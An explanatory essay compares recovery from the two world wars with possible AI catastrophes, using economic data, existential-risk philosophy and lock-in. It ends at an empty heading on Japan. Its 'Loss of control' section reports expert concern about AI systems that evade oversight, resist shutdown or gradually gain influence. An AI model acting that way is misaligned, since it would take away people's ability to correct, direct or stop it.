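# Recovery after the World Wars, and Whether an AI Catastrophe Could Be Recovered From

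## What the post-war recoveries are said to show about AI

Between 1914 and 1945, two world wars killed tens of millions of people and wrecked cities, factories and railways across Europe and East Asia. Yet Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union regained their pre-war output within about three to eleven years of 1945, and both wars are barely visible on a chart of rich countries' growth over a century or more. Some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) reason from this record that if AI changes the world as much as industry did, it may cause disasters on the scale of the world wars, and people may recover from those too. Others reply that certain AI disasters would leave no one alive to rebuild, or leave people without the power to do so.

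### Why people compare AI with the industrial revolution

Historians usually date the industrial revolution to Britain between about 1760 and 1830, though its effects took longer to show. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure them with data going back to 1000 BCE. World output per head, in price-adjusted dollars, stayed between roughly $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800. It was about $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Average life expectancy changed by perhaps five years over the pre-industrial period, and by 2000 it was about 36 years higher. Muehlhauser found no other transition in recorded history of remotely similar size. He assumed that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the change, but acknowledged that this is hard to prove and quite possibly wrong.

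That makes it the natural comparison for anyone who expects very large effects from AI. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation for which Muehlhauser began his study, defined "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists make the same comparison using the idea of a general purpose technology, which has many uses and raises productivity across the whole economy. Niall Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, suggested that AI could succeed steam, electricity and computing as such a technology, and expected its full economic effect to take time. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2025) also thought AI might be comparable to the industrial revolution, "but happening on a much faster timescale". This difference over speed matters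 because a faster transition would leave less time to correct mistakes.

Most people alive today are far richer and longer-lived than their ancestors of 1800, so comparing AI to industrialization sounds comforting. But the factories that made cloth and fertilizer also made shells. Muehlhauser's measures of technological power include the historian Ian Morris's index of war-making capacity, which gives the West 250 points in 2000 and no army anywhere before 1600 even 0.2. Anyone who says AI will follow the path of industry therefore has to account for 1914 to 1945, when industrial states used that capacity against each other. The wars are the hard case for the comforting view, but they are also its best evidence, since if people recovered even from these, they might recover from a great deal.

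### The argument and the reply

The argument tends to come up as a passing remark. Written out, it has five steps:

1. Industrialization armed the worst wars in history.
2. Output and population came back within years or decades.
3. So the disasters of industrialization were bounded: terrible while they lasted, but limited in their lasting effect on the world's prospects.
4. AI is a transformation of like kind.
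5. So the disasters of AI will be bounded too.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and steps 3 and 5 are conclusions. Steps 1 to 3 concern the past, and historical evidence can support or refute them. Step 4 draws an analogy from that history.

People who reason by comparison expect an unknown case to turn out the way a similar, known case did. How much trust this deserves depends on whether the two cases share whatever produced the outcome. Suppose a house survived a storm, and another of the same design is about to face one. The shared design is reassuring if it saved the first house, but if a hill sheltered that house, the owner of the second should check for similar shelter. AI and steam power may be alike in many ways, such as spreading through the whole economy, displacing workers and strengthening armies, without sharing whatever let people rebuild after 1945.

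The reply to this argument is that the wars' damage stayed bounded because recovery was possible, and some AI failures may not allow recovery. This reply is compatible with the first three steps. The dispute is over whether "of like kind" in step 4 covers the ability to recover, and the size of the economic change cannot settle that.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a popular version of the reply at a London festival in 2023, Chloe Taylor (2023) reported for Fortune in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. Harari conceded that steam engines and aeroplanes had prompted similar fears and that "in the end it was okay", but said that for AI "in the end is not good enough". He counted European imperialism, communism and Nazism among the failed experiments of the industrial age, and said that people had needed a century or a century and a half of such experiments to get things right.

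He was making two objections at once. One is about the price: even if humanity survives, he said, the process may destroy hundreds of millions of lives. That objection grants that recovery happens and denies that it is much comfort. The other is that "maybe we don't survive it this time", and only this one denies step 5. (Harari's figure of "billions" of lives lost to the earlier experiments is loose. Muehlhauser's estimates for the two world wars, Stalin's rule and Mao's rule add up to about 6% of world population, which is under 200 million people, though that leaves out imperialism.)

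### Muehlhauser's guess about 15%

Muehlhauser put a number on how large a disaster civilization can absorb, which is the nearest thing to a quantitative version of the comforting view. He listed the deadliest events in recorded history that lasted 30 years or less and estimated the share of the world's population each one killed. He kept those that killed about 1% or more, and also kept the First World War because readers would expect to see it.

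| Event | Years (CE) | Share of world population lost |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion (China) | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Xin Dynasty (China) | 9–24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming Dynasty (China) | 1635–1662 | 4.6% |
| 1918 influenza pandemic | 1918–1919 | 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | 2.7% |
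| Taiping Rebellion (China) | 1850–1864 | 1.6% |
| Mao Zedong's rule | 1949–1976 | 1.6% |
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 1.4% |
| Joseph Stalin's rule | 1928–1953 | 1% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% |

The table complicates step 1. By Muehlhauser's count, the Second World War killed more people than any other event, but Genghis Khan's armies, which had no factories, killed more than three times as large a share of the people then alive. "Worst" in step 1 therefore has to mean the number killed or the power to destroy.

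Muehlhauser then asked which of these events had been "transformative" in the negative sense. His threshold was very high. An event had to amount to a reverse industrial revolution, after which human well-being falls within a century or two to roughly its pre-industrial level or below. None came close. On a chart of world population, the Second World War is a small kink in a rising curve.

To set a threshold, he started from the worst shock since industrialization began. He treated the First World War and the 1918 influenza as one catastrophe, because they came so close together and the war made the pandemic worse. Together they killed 4.1% of the world's population. He guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that he should start to worry seriously at about four times that, or 16.4%, which he rounded to 15% to avoid false precision. That was about 1.1 billion people in 2017 and would be over 1.2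 billion today. In a bolder version of this speculation, he suggested that it might take the deaths of 15% of humanity or more to knock civilization off its current upward course, at least if deaths are the cause. He found this slightly reassuring about, for example, an engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people.

These two versions are not equally strong. Muehlhauser was calculating the level at which he would begin to worry seriously, which is quite different from a level that civilization can be expected to withstand. His inputs are also uncertain. The scholarly estimate of influenza deaths on which he mainly relied was about 50 million, with a warning that the true figure could be twice that. At 100 million, the combined toll would be a little over 6%, and four times that is about 25%. A deadlier pandemic would thus have produced a higher threshold, because the method scales up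 from a shock that people survived.

Muehlhauser's own caveats go further than this:

- History holds no example of a rapid loss of more than 10% of world population, and none of more than 5% since industrialization. Nothing in the record shows where the breaking point lies. He borrowed an image from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, of someone tending a sapling with little experience of saplings and no idea how they work. That person could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.
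- The medieval disasters may teach little about today. They struck a world in which population growth ate up most gains in output, so there was no rising path to fall off. A fast upward course may be easier to derail than a long flat one is to escape.
- A catastrophe could have done lasting harm without leaving a visible bend in any curve, by preventing an improvement that was about to come. Muehlhauser doubted that this had happened, though without strong confidence.
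- Far fewer deaths might be enough, depending on who died and where. A worldwide authoritarian regime could bend the curves of human well-being downward without killing a billion people at all.

He also said that it would not take much study or debate to make him heavily revise the whole speculation or drop it.

Muehlhauser's remark about nuclear weapons comes from a related speculation. He suspected that productivity and political freedom explain most of the variation in human well-being across recorded history, and so are the two main things to work on for anyone who wants to improve life. He then withdrew this claim for the period since the invention of nuclear weapons because of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The same qualification applies to the 15%, since his baseline is a shock from 1914 to 1919, before nuclear weapons existed.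 Morris, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, noted that by 1966 a single Soviet missile could carry more than thirty times the explosive power of all the bombs that the United States dropped on Germany in the Second World War.

### Loss of control as the test case

Muehlhauser's last caveat, about a regime that does its harm without mass death, bears most directly on AI. Many researchers worry most about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen suddenly, through systems that evade oversight and resist shutdown, or slowly, as AI gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recognizes the slow route.

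After 1945 the damage was immense, but people still governed and could decide to rebuild. Loss of control to AI is the test case for this comparison because it might leave most people alive and the factories running, yet take that decision away from them. Counting deaths, or even output, could miss the disaster altogether.

Calling an event a loss of control does not settle whether people could recover from it. Under the stricter definition, regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". The world wars were extremely costly and people recovered from them, but they offer no parallel for the impossible case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers only to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and leaves open whether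 they could regain it. Anyone who uses the stricter definition to argue that loss of control is irrecoverable has partly assumed the conclusion.

Experts also disagree about whether humans will lose control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but below the level needed for loss of control. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of an approaching "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The country's AI Security Institute, a government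 body that tests advanced models, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Steps for judging the argument

To judge the argument, a reader first has to settle what "recovery" means, because a country can regain its old output and still be far below where it would have been without the war. The figures for Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union come next, followed by those for long-run growth. Together they determine whether step 2 is true and how much of step 3 follows from it.

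Finding out why the recoveries happened is harder. It requires also studying wars and losses from which people never recovered, because the successes alone don't show what recovery required. It also requires allowing for luck, because only survivors can study the record, and the record contains no full-scale nuclear war. The result is a list of the conditions that recovery depended on. The reader can then ask of each possible AI failure whether it would leave those conditions in place, and whether people who lost control once would get a second try.

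## Deciding what counts as recovery and what counts as irrecoverable loss

The claim that a country "recovered" from a war within ten years can be true by one measure and false by another. There are at least five yardsticks to choose from:

- Level: output regains its pre-war figure. This is recovery to level, and it is what people usually mean when they give a number of years. The three to eleven years for Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union are of this kind.
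- Trend: output regains the path it would have followed without the war. This is recovery to trend.
- Growth rate: the economy again grows at its normal pace, whatever size it has shrunk to.
- Population: the number of people regains its old level, or its old trend.
- Cumulative loss: everything the country failed to produce between the shock and the return to trend. Nobody ever makes this good, because a factory that stood idle in 1946 cannot go back and do that year's work.

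### One war, five answers

A hypothetical country has an output of 100, which has been growing by 2% a year. An instantaneous war cuts that output to 60. Its output after the war depends on how fast it then grows.

Suppose first that it grows by 7% a year. Economists call such unusually fast growth catch-up growth. It is possible because the economy is producing far less than its skills and known technology allow. Output after t years is 60 × 1.07^t, which reaches 100 after about seven and a half years. But the trend has been rising by 2% a year, so output meets it only when 60 × 1.07^t equals 100 × 1.02^t, after about 10.7 years, at a level of about 124. The area between the two curves up to that point is about 250, or two and a half years of pre-war output.

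If the country grows by only 2% a year, as it did before the war, it regains its old level after about 26 years but never catches up with its prewar trend.

| Yardstick | 7% growth after the war | 2% growth after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Old level regained | after about 7.5 years | after about 26 years |
| Old trend regained | after about 10.7 years | never; output stays 40% below it |
| Growth of at least 2% | at once | at once |
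| Cumulative loss, in years of pre-war output | about 2.5 | about 13.5 by year 26, and still rising |

Growth rates are the easiest of these figures to misread. Judged by growth alone, the second country recovered on the first day of peace, even though it will always be 40% poorer than it would otherwise have been. Much of the first country's 7% growth reflects how far its economy had fallen.

"Never" in the second column also needs care. An economy that stays permanently 40% below a path growing at 2% a year still reaches every income level on that path, but 26 years late. Whether that counts as a lasting catastrophe or a long delay depends on what one is worried about.

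Recovery to trend is the better test of whether a war did lasting harm, but it has a serious weakness because nobody can observe what the trend would have been without the war. It has to be estimated, usually by extending the pre-war line, as the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy did to explain the post-war booms. Small differences in that estimate can change the recovery time by years. If the invented country's true trend was 1% a year, it returns to trend in under 9 years at 7% growth, but if the trend was 3%, it takes over 13. A longer war also delays the return to trend. If the fighting lasts five years and output is at 60 when peace comes, the trend has meanwhile risen to 110, and the return to trend takes 12.7 years from the peace instead of 10.7, although the time needed to regain the pre-war level is unchanged.

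Deaths can make a recovery look faster. Living standards are usually compared by output per head, which is gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) divided by population and adjusted for prices. Suppose the war also killed a tenth of the invented country's people, and the population then stayed constant. With 7% growth, output per head regains its old level after six years instead of seven and a half, because fewer people are left to share what the country makes.

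Headcounts are not much more informative. A population that keeps growing by 1% a year makes up a loss of a tenth in under eleven years, though it stays a tenth below its earlier trend. A loss of 2.9%, Muehlhauser's figure for the Second World War, would take about three years to make up, which is why the war is only a small kink in the curve of world population. On a similar chart in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), even the Holocaust is barely visible. The chart is accurate, but it is a poor measure of harm and can support very little beyond claims about population size.

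### Losses that no later growth makes good

None of the five yardsticks separates a bad recovery from no recovery. The country that grew by 2% never regained its trend, yet its people still have much the same future as before. The idea of an irrecoverable catastrophe, a disaster after which humanity cannot regain its former prospects, comes from moral philosophy. Much of the discussion goes back to two pages at the end of a book about personal identity and ethics.

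In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. If only deaths counted, most people would be right, since going from peace to the 99% war kills 99 times as many people as going from 99% to 100%. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. Extinction would rule out the rest of that history, which survivors of the 99% war would still have ahead of them.

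Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in all three probably lie in future centuries.

Parfit's comparison works only if the survivors of the 99% war recover. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective*, accept the ethics but challenge this demographic assumption. If the surviving 1% multiply only at the rate at which humanity would have grown anyway, every later generation is 1% of the size it would have been. The 99% war then destroys 99% of future lives as well as 99% of present ones, and the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction,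 as most people thought. Parfit's ranking holds only if the survivors catch up, for example because land and resources limit the population and a small one has room to grow back to that limit. That seems likely enough over a very long period, but the most famous argument for treating extinction as special still depends on a claim about recovery to trend.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The paper defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

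He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, the kind of event that the comforting argument relies on, as a global endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover from it. He put "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" in the same category. He called the worst disasters of the past, including the two world wars, "mere ripples" from the point of view of humanity as a whole. But he argued that this experience has left people unprepared for a danger that allows no second trial, because they learned to manage wars, epidemics and accidents by trial and error and so have no habits or institutions suited to it.

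The 2013 version changed the wording in two places, to refer to *premature* extinction and to the destruction of humanity's potential for *desirable* development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the first change is necessary because humanity will certainly die out at some point, if only when the universe runs down, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe. The second change introduces value judgments, as Bostrom acknowledged. Extinction is a matter of fact, but whether a surviving civilization is "dismally and irremediably flawed" depends partly on what one thinks a good civilization would be.

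The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its most widely used form. An existential risk, wrote Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and he distinguished three ways in which that could happen:

- Extinction leaves a world without humans.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves humans but no civilization, and no way back to one.
- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilization intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

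Ord deliberately set a high bar for what counts as irrecoverable loss. He excluded even a terrible new dark age if people could eventually recover from it.

Whether a catastrophe fits the second or third of Ord's forms depends mostly on whether it is "unrecoverable", and anyone who calls it that has to justify the label. Bostrom conceded this for collapse, since one might expect people to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war had brought civilization down completely. Anyone who describes a collapse as permanent therefore has to explain why people would not rebuild. This concession favours the comforting argument when a collapse leaves people alive and free to act, because eventual recovery is then the natural expectation. It is much less natural to expect recovery from a dystopia, where the obstacle is somebody or something keeping things as they are rather than a shortage of people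 or tools.

### Lock-in

In its narrow sense, lock-in is a state of affairs that those in power can keep in place indefinitely, so that later generations cannot correct it. Ord used the word more broadly, for all three of his forms of catastrophe, because each one fixes some part of the future: whether there are humans, whether they have a civilization, or what kind of civilization it is. The narrow sense is more useful for a comparison with 1945.

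Irrecoverable loss is hard to define well. The philosopher William MacAskill rejects the obvious definition, a state that nobody can leave, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. That definition would exclude some of the cases he regards as central, such as rulers who shape a society to their liking and keep it that way forever, even though they could change course whenever they wished.

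One remedy is to define lock-in by probability rather than impossibility. The post *What is lock-in* quotes the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill prefers a definition from an earlier paper by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which lock-in happens at a particular moment. Before that moment, people are really uncertain how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and after it far fewer outcomes remain likely. This definition includes cases in which the world keeps changing. If one great power came to dominate the world permanently, its government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but its victory would still have ruled out a great many futures. Under this broader definition, lock-in is a matter of degree. MacAskill accepts this and says that no clear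 line separates it from other lasting effects of history.

When judging whether a society can recover, it helps to ask who can change its course. In MacAskill's example, only the rulers can, so the society has lost the ability to correct its mistakes, even if every mistake is reversible in principle.

Bostrom's ten-year Reich differs from a dystopia in Ord's sense only in how long it lasts. A visitor who spent a year under each might notice no difference, so a claim that a regime is locked in is always a prediction. Past tyrannies are a poor guide to such predictions because, as MacAskill explains, their rulers died, could not fix their successors' values, could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes, and faced rivals abroad. He thinks technology, above all AI, could remove each of these limits. If he is wrong, an unrecoverable dystopia is much harder to imagine.

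### Leigh's formula

Economists have written much less than philosophers about losses of this kind. In the 2026 Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh tried to fit them into his discipline's standard tools. The text, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), starts from a feature that recessions, floods and wars share and that economists rarely mention, which is that recovery is possible. Leigh then wrote down the usual expression for the welfare of a society over time, with one extra term:

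W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

The parts are as follows:

- W is the total value of the future, seen from today.
- E means "expected value". Nobody knows which future will happen, so the formula averages over the possible ones, giving each a weight equal to its probability.
- The integral sign ∫, with dt at the end, adds up everything that follows over all moments t from now on.
- e^(−ρt) is the discount factor. It makes welfare count for less the further off it is, and the discount rate ρ sets how quickly. At 5% a year, welfare 14 years away counts for half as much as welfare today.
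- c_t is consumption at time t, and u(c_t) is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from it.
- S_t is the survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction.

In an ordinary disaster, c falls and later recovers, as output did in the invented country with 7% growth, and W is lower by a finite amount. In extinction, S drops to 0 permanently, so the sum loses all later years, however rich they would have been. Leigh concluded that extinction differs from war or recession in structure as well as scale, with "no rebound, no catch-up growth, no later generation to repair the damage."

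The discount rate, ρ, strongly affects how much worse this makes extinction. Suppose humanity would otherwise have one unit of welfare a year forever, and compare immediate extinction with a disaster that halves welfare for ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, extinction loses 20 units and the disaster about 4, so extinction is only five times as bad. At 1% it is 21 times as bad, and at 0.1% about 200 times. The loss from the disaster hardly changes across these rates, so almost all of the difference comes from how much the distant future counts.

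Leigh thinks that discount rates of 3 to 5%, common in economics, make sense for streams of income but not for lives. He notes that at 5%, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all eight billion people alive today. This is a strong reason not to discount people merely for being born later, but it doesn't settle which rate to use. Readers who see a confident estimate of how bad extinction would be should first check what value of ρ it uses.

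The formula captures extinction well and Ord's other two forms less well. In a permanent collapse, S stays at 1 because people are still alive, but consumption falls and never recovers. Leigh allows for this by saying that a catastrophe severe enough to rule out recovery could belong in the same category as extinction. A permanent dystopia is harder to capture, because S stays at 1 and c need not fall. A regime that nobody could remove might run the economy very well, and if u depends only on consumption, W would show no loss. To represent what people had lost, an economist would have to add something to u, such as political freedom or a say in decisions, and decide how much it was worth, which is a value judgment of the kind Bostrom acknowledged in his 2013 definition.

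The survival term also does not measure how many people survive. It is 1 whether eight billion people are alive or eighty million, so Parfit's 99% war does not affect it. If c means consumption per head, and the survivors have enough land and machines, the formula might show only a modest dip. Economists can fix this by valuing the lost lives directly. Leigh cites work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who found that when lost lives are counted this way, disasters are much more costly than the lost consumption suggests.

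### What "recoverable" leaves open

The 99% war also tests the distinction between recoverable and irrecoverable loss. If its survivors grew in number by 1% a year, they would regain the old population in about 460 years. On Parfit's scale, where the possible history of civilization is a day, that is four hundredths of a second. So a war that killed some eight billion people would count as a recoverable event, and a fairly brief one. This follows from the definition and is no reason to reject it, but the word "recoverable" should give little comfort, because it describes what could come after a disaster. Harari's complaint about the harm done by the industrial age still holds even if every one of that age's disasters was recoverable in this sense.

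The answer also depends on the time horizon. Most people would say that a country held down by a dictatorship for eighty years had lost something for good, since almost everyone alive at the start died under it. Bostrom and Ord consider eighty years insignificant. Bostrom wrote that in this context a delay of even several million years is "brief", and argued that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilization is to stay at a middling level rather than rise above it or fall below it. On that horizon, the invented country's 26-year lag is too short to matter. A historian of post-war Europe and a philosopher of existential risk can therefore use the word "recovery" for things that differ in length by a factor of a hundred thousand, and an argument that switches between the two meanings proves nothing. Post-war recoveries took years or decades, so they are direct evidence about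 recovery on that timescale but only weak evidence about what happens over millennia.

Whether a loss counts as recoverable also depends on whose prospects count. Bostrom noted that a conventional world war, though endurable for humanity, could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. A country's recovery in output is an average over the people who are still there, so it leaves out those who were murdered and can leave out those whom new borders placed in another country.

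Recovery can also be defined to include beings other than humans. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, not to *Homo sapiens*, and Ord, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, said that he did not mean to exclude animals, humanity's successors or creatures elsewhere. On this broader view, even human extinction may be less final than it looks. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Together these guesses leave about a one in four chance that no civilization replaces ours. If a replacement would be as good as a human civilization, preventing human extinction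 is worth roughly 75% less than it first appears.

Those are guesses made without evidence, and Bostrom was more doubtful. He thought it far from certain that a new intelligent species would evolve, or that it would care about anything humans have reason to value. But the exercise helps separate two meanings of "recovery" in the AI debate. A world run by machines might qualify if the word means that some civilization flourishes in the end, but not if it means that humans regain their own prospects. The second meaning fits the comparison with Germany and Japan, where the people who had suffered the losses, or their children, recovered.

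### The person-affecting objection

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but it does not harm the people who would have been born later, since they never exist and so cannot be worse off. This reverses Parfit's ranking. Going from 99% killed to 100% adds only the deaths of the last 1%, so it is a smaller loss than going from peace to 99% killed. Anyone who takes this view has little reason to treat irrecoverable disasters as a separate category, and should worry more about how many people a disaster kills.

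Parfit replied that the view fails in cases unrelated to extinction. A large social policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two the people alive will be entirely different from those who would have lived without it. Suppose a government chooses a risky source of energy that causes a catastrophe generations later. The victims would never have been born under the safer policy, so if their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them or for anyone else. Yet something is clearly wrong with the choice. This is the non-identity problem, and Parfit concluded from it that an adequate principle has to concern the quality and quantity of people's lives, not only the effects on particular people.

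The reply weakens the person-affecting view more than it supports a replacement. Parfit admitted that he had not found the principle he was looking for. The simplest candidate, adding up all wellbeing, leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. A reader can reasonably think that unborn generations count for something without accepting that they count as much as Parfit's comparison suggests. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) argued more modestly that the Cold War debate over whether it was better to be "red or dead" was too narrow a basis for judging nuclear deterrence, chiefly because it ignored what a nuclear war would do to future generations.

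The disagreement may also matter less in practice. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who asked how much was worth spending to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone if future generations counted for nothing. Jones used the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk implicitly values a life at $10 million. Some versions of his model justified spending 1% of GDP every year, and his baseline "selfish" version justified more than 8%. This is an argument for caution based on present lives alone, but it concerns mass death, not irrecoverable loss specifically.

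The person-affecting objection has least force against lock-in. It depends on people never existing, as happens after extinction, but a permanent dystopia would have inhabitants. Those born long after it began raise the non-identity problem again, since a different history would have produced different people, but those alive when it began would plainly have lost something they had. If a permanent loss of human control over AI began in the next few decades, it would affect people alive now, and a strict person-affecting philosopher could count it as a grave harm to them without considering the unborn.

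## Measuring recovery in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union

Most dates for economic recovery after 1945 are based on the British economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output across many countries and years. Harrison (2010), in *The Soviet Union after 1945*, used them to find the year in which each European country's output per head passed its 1938 level. The Soviet Union passed it in 1948 and Germany in 1954. Japan's output per head had passed its 1940 level by 1956, according to Okazaki (2015) in *Lessons from the Japanese Miracle*. Those dates are three, nine and eleven years after 1945.

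These dates for recovery to level depend on choices about borders, base years and missing data, some of which change the dates considerably. With a common base year, for instance, Japan's recovery takes eight or nine years instead of eleven.

Maddison died in 2010, and other researchers have maintained the database since. The 2023 version, presented in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, uses newer prices and corrects some comparisons between countries, especially between the United States and Britain. But a recovery date depends only on how a country's output compares with its own past, and the compilers try to keep each country's growth consistent with its national accounts. The main revisions they describe concern China, Britain, the United States and the centuries before 1870. None of this gives a reason to change the recovery dates for Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union.

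### Germany

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, put Germany's war deaths at about 9% of its pre-war population. In the British and American occupation zones, fighting and bombing destroyed industrial plant and equipment equal to 17% of the 1936 stock. This gross figure leaves out what Germans built during the war. The economic historian Tamás Vonyó reported in a VoxEU column that Germany's industrial capital grew by 20% between 1936 and 1945. If both figures are right, wartime investment added roughly twice as much as the Allies destroyed. Germany's lasting physical losses were more in housing, vehicles and ships than in factories.

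German output rose until 1944, when it was 24% above its 1938 level, and then fell by 29% in 1945. The 1944 peak is a poor measure of recovery because the war was taking about 70% of national income in 1943, and no one wanted to return to a war economy after 1945. Total output in 1945 was only 12% below its 1938 level. Harrison also measured the depth of each country's slump by finding the most recent earlier year that was as poor as 1945. That year was 1936 for Germany, 1895 for France and 1869 for the Netherlands.

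On these figures, Germany had a mild slump and then a surprisingly weak recovery. Harrison calculated that its output per head grew by only 2% a year between 1945 and 1954, the lowest rate of the eleven countries he compared, even though this was the period of West Germany's "economic miracle".

The starting point explains this. Germany fought until May 1945, so the figure for that year includes four months of a war economy that was still producing thousands of tanks and aircraft. Output probably reached its lowest point in 1946. An official West German table, *Entwicklung des Volkseinkommens 1936, 1938 und 1945 bis 1951* ("Development of National Income"), has no German entry for 1945, 1946 or 1947, so any figure for the lowest point is a later reconstruction. But output per head must have fallen further after 1945. Nine years of growth at 2% add up to about 20%, which would put output per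 head in 1945 about 16% below its pre-war level. It was also about 16% below that level in 1950, even though markets had been reviving since the currency reform of 1948. It then grew by between 4 and 5% a year until 1954.

Measuring growth from the lowest point would give a much higher rate. If output per head in 1946 was half its 1938 level, for example, it grew by about 9% a year from then until 1954. The recovery date is the same either way and is more reliable than the growth rate.

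Border changes cause a different problem. After the war Germany lost its eastern provinces to Poland and the Soviet Union, and the rest split into two states. Maddison estimated output within one fixed set of borders for the whole period. *Aggregate and Per Capita GDP in Europe, 1870-2000* (Broadberry and Klein, 2011) instead uses the borders of the time, and gives two sets of figures for 1950 to link the periods. German output in 1950 was 1% below its 1937 level within the inter-war borders, but the two post-war German states together produced 15% less than the old Germany had. Output per head was $4,075 within either set of borders (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries), 16% below 1937. That is a good reason to judge recovery by output per head when borders have moved, though the two figures agree partly because Broadberry and Klein often adjusted output in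 proportion to population.

An average for the whole of Germany also combines two quite different recoveries. In 1950 output per head was $4,424 in West Germany and $3,127 in East Germany, or 9% and 35% below the 1937 national average. If each state had then grown at its average rate for 1950 to 1973, the West would have passed the 1937 average in about 1952 and the East in about 1960. These dates are rough because neither state grew at a steady rate and the two regions were not equally rich before the war. Even so, the national recovery date of 1954 is too late for the West, where most Germans lived, and several years too early for the East.

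Recovery is even harder to measure by population, because migration can hide wartime losses. The two German states had 68.4 million inhabitants in 1950, slightly more than the 67.8 million in Germany in 1937, and on less land. The 1950 total included many ethnic Germans expelled from central and eastern Europe. Vonyó estimates that governments there expelled 13 million to post-war Germany and Austria, and that another two million died or went missing in the deportations.

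Comparing the population of the same territory before and after the war helps separate the effect of births from that of the expellees. About nine million Germans had lived in the lost eastern provinces of Prussia, so the land that remained German held about 59 million people before the war. By 1950 it held over nine million more, but without the 13 million expellees it would have held about 55 million, some 6% fewer than before the war. Some of the expellees went to Austria, which makes the true shortfall smaller, but Austria's population grew by less than 200,000 between 1937 and 1950, so it cannot have absorbed many. Births had therefore probably not replaced Germany's dead by 1950, and the expellees had more than made up for the shortfall.

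This calculation combines East and West Germany because many people also moved from East to West. West Germany, which had 50 million inhabitants in 1950, gained people from both movements.

The expulsions did not increase Europe's total population. Czechoslovakia's population fell from 15.3 million in 1937 to 12.4 million in 1950. Poland's fell from 34.4 million to 24.8 million, partly because its borders moved. According to Vonyó, neither country made up the loss until the 1960s.

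### Japan

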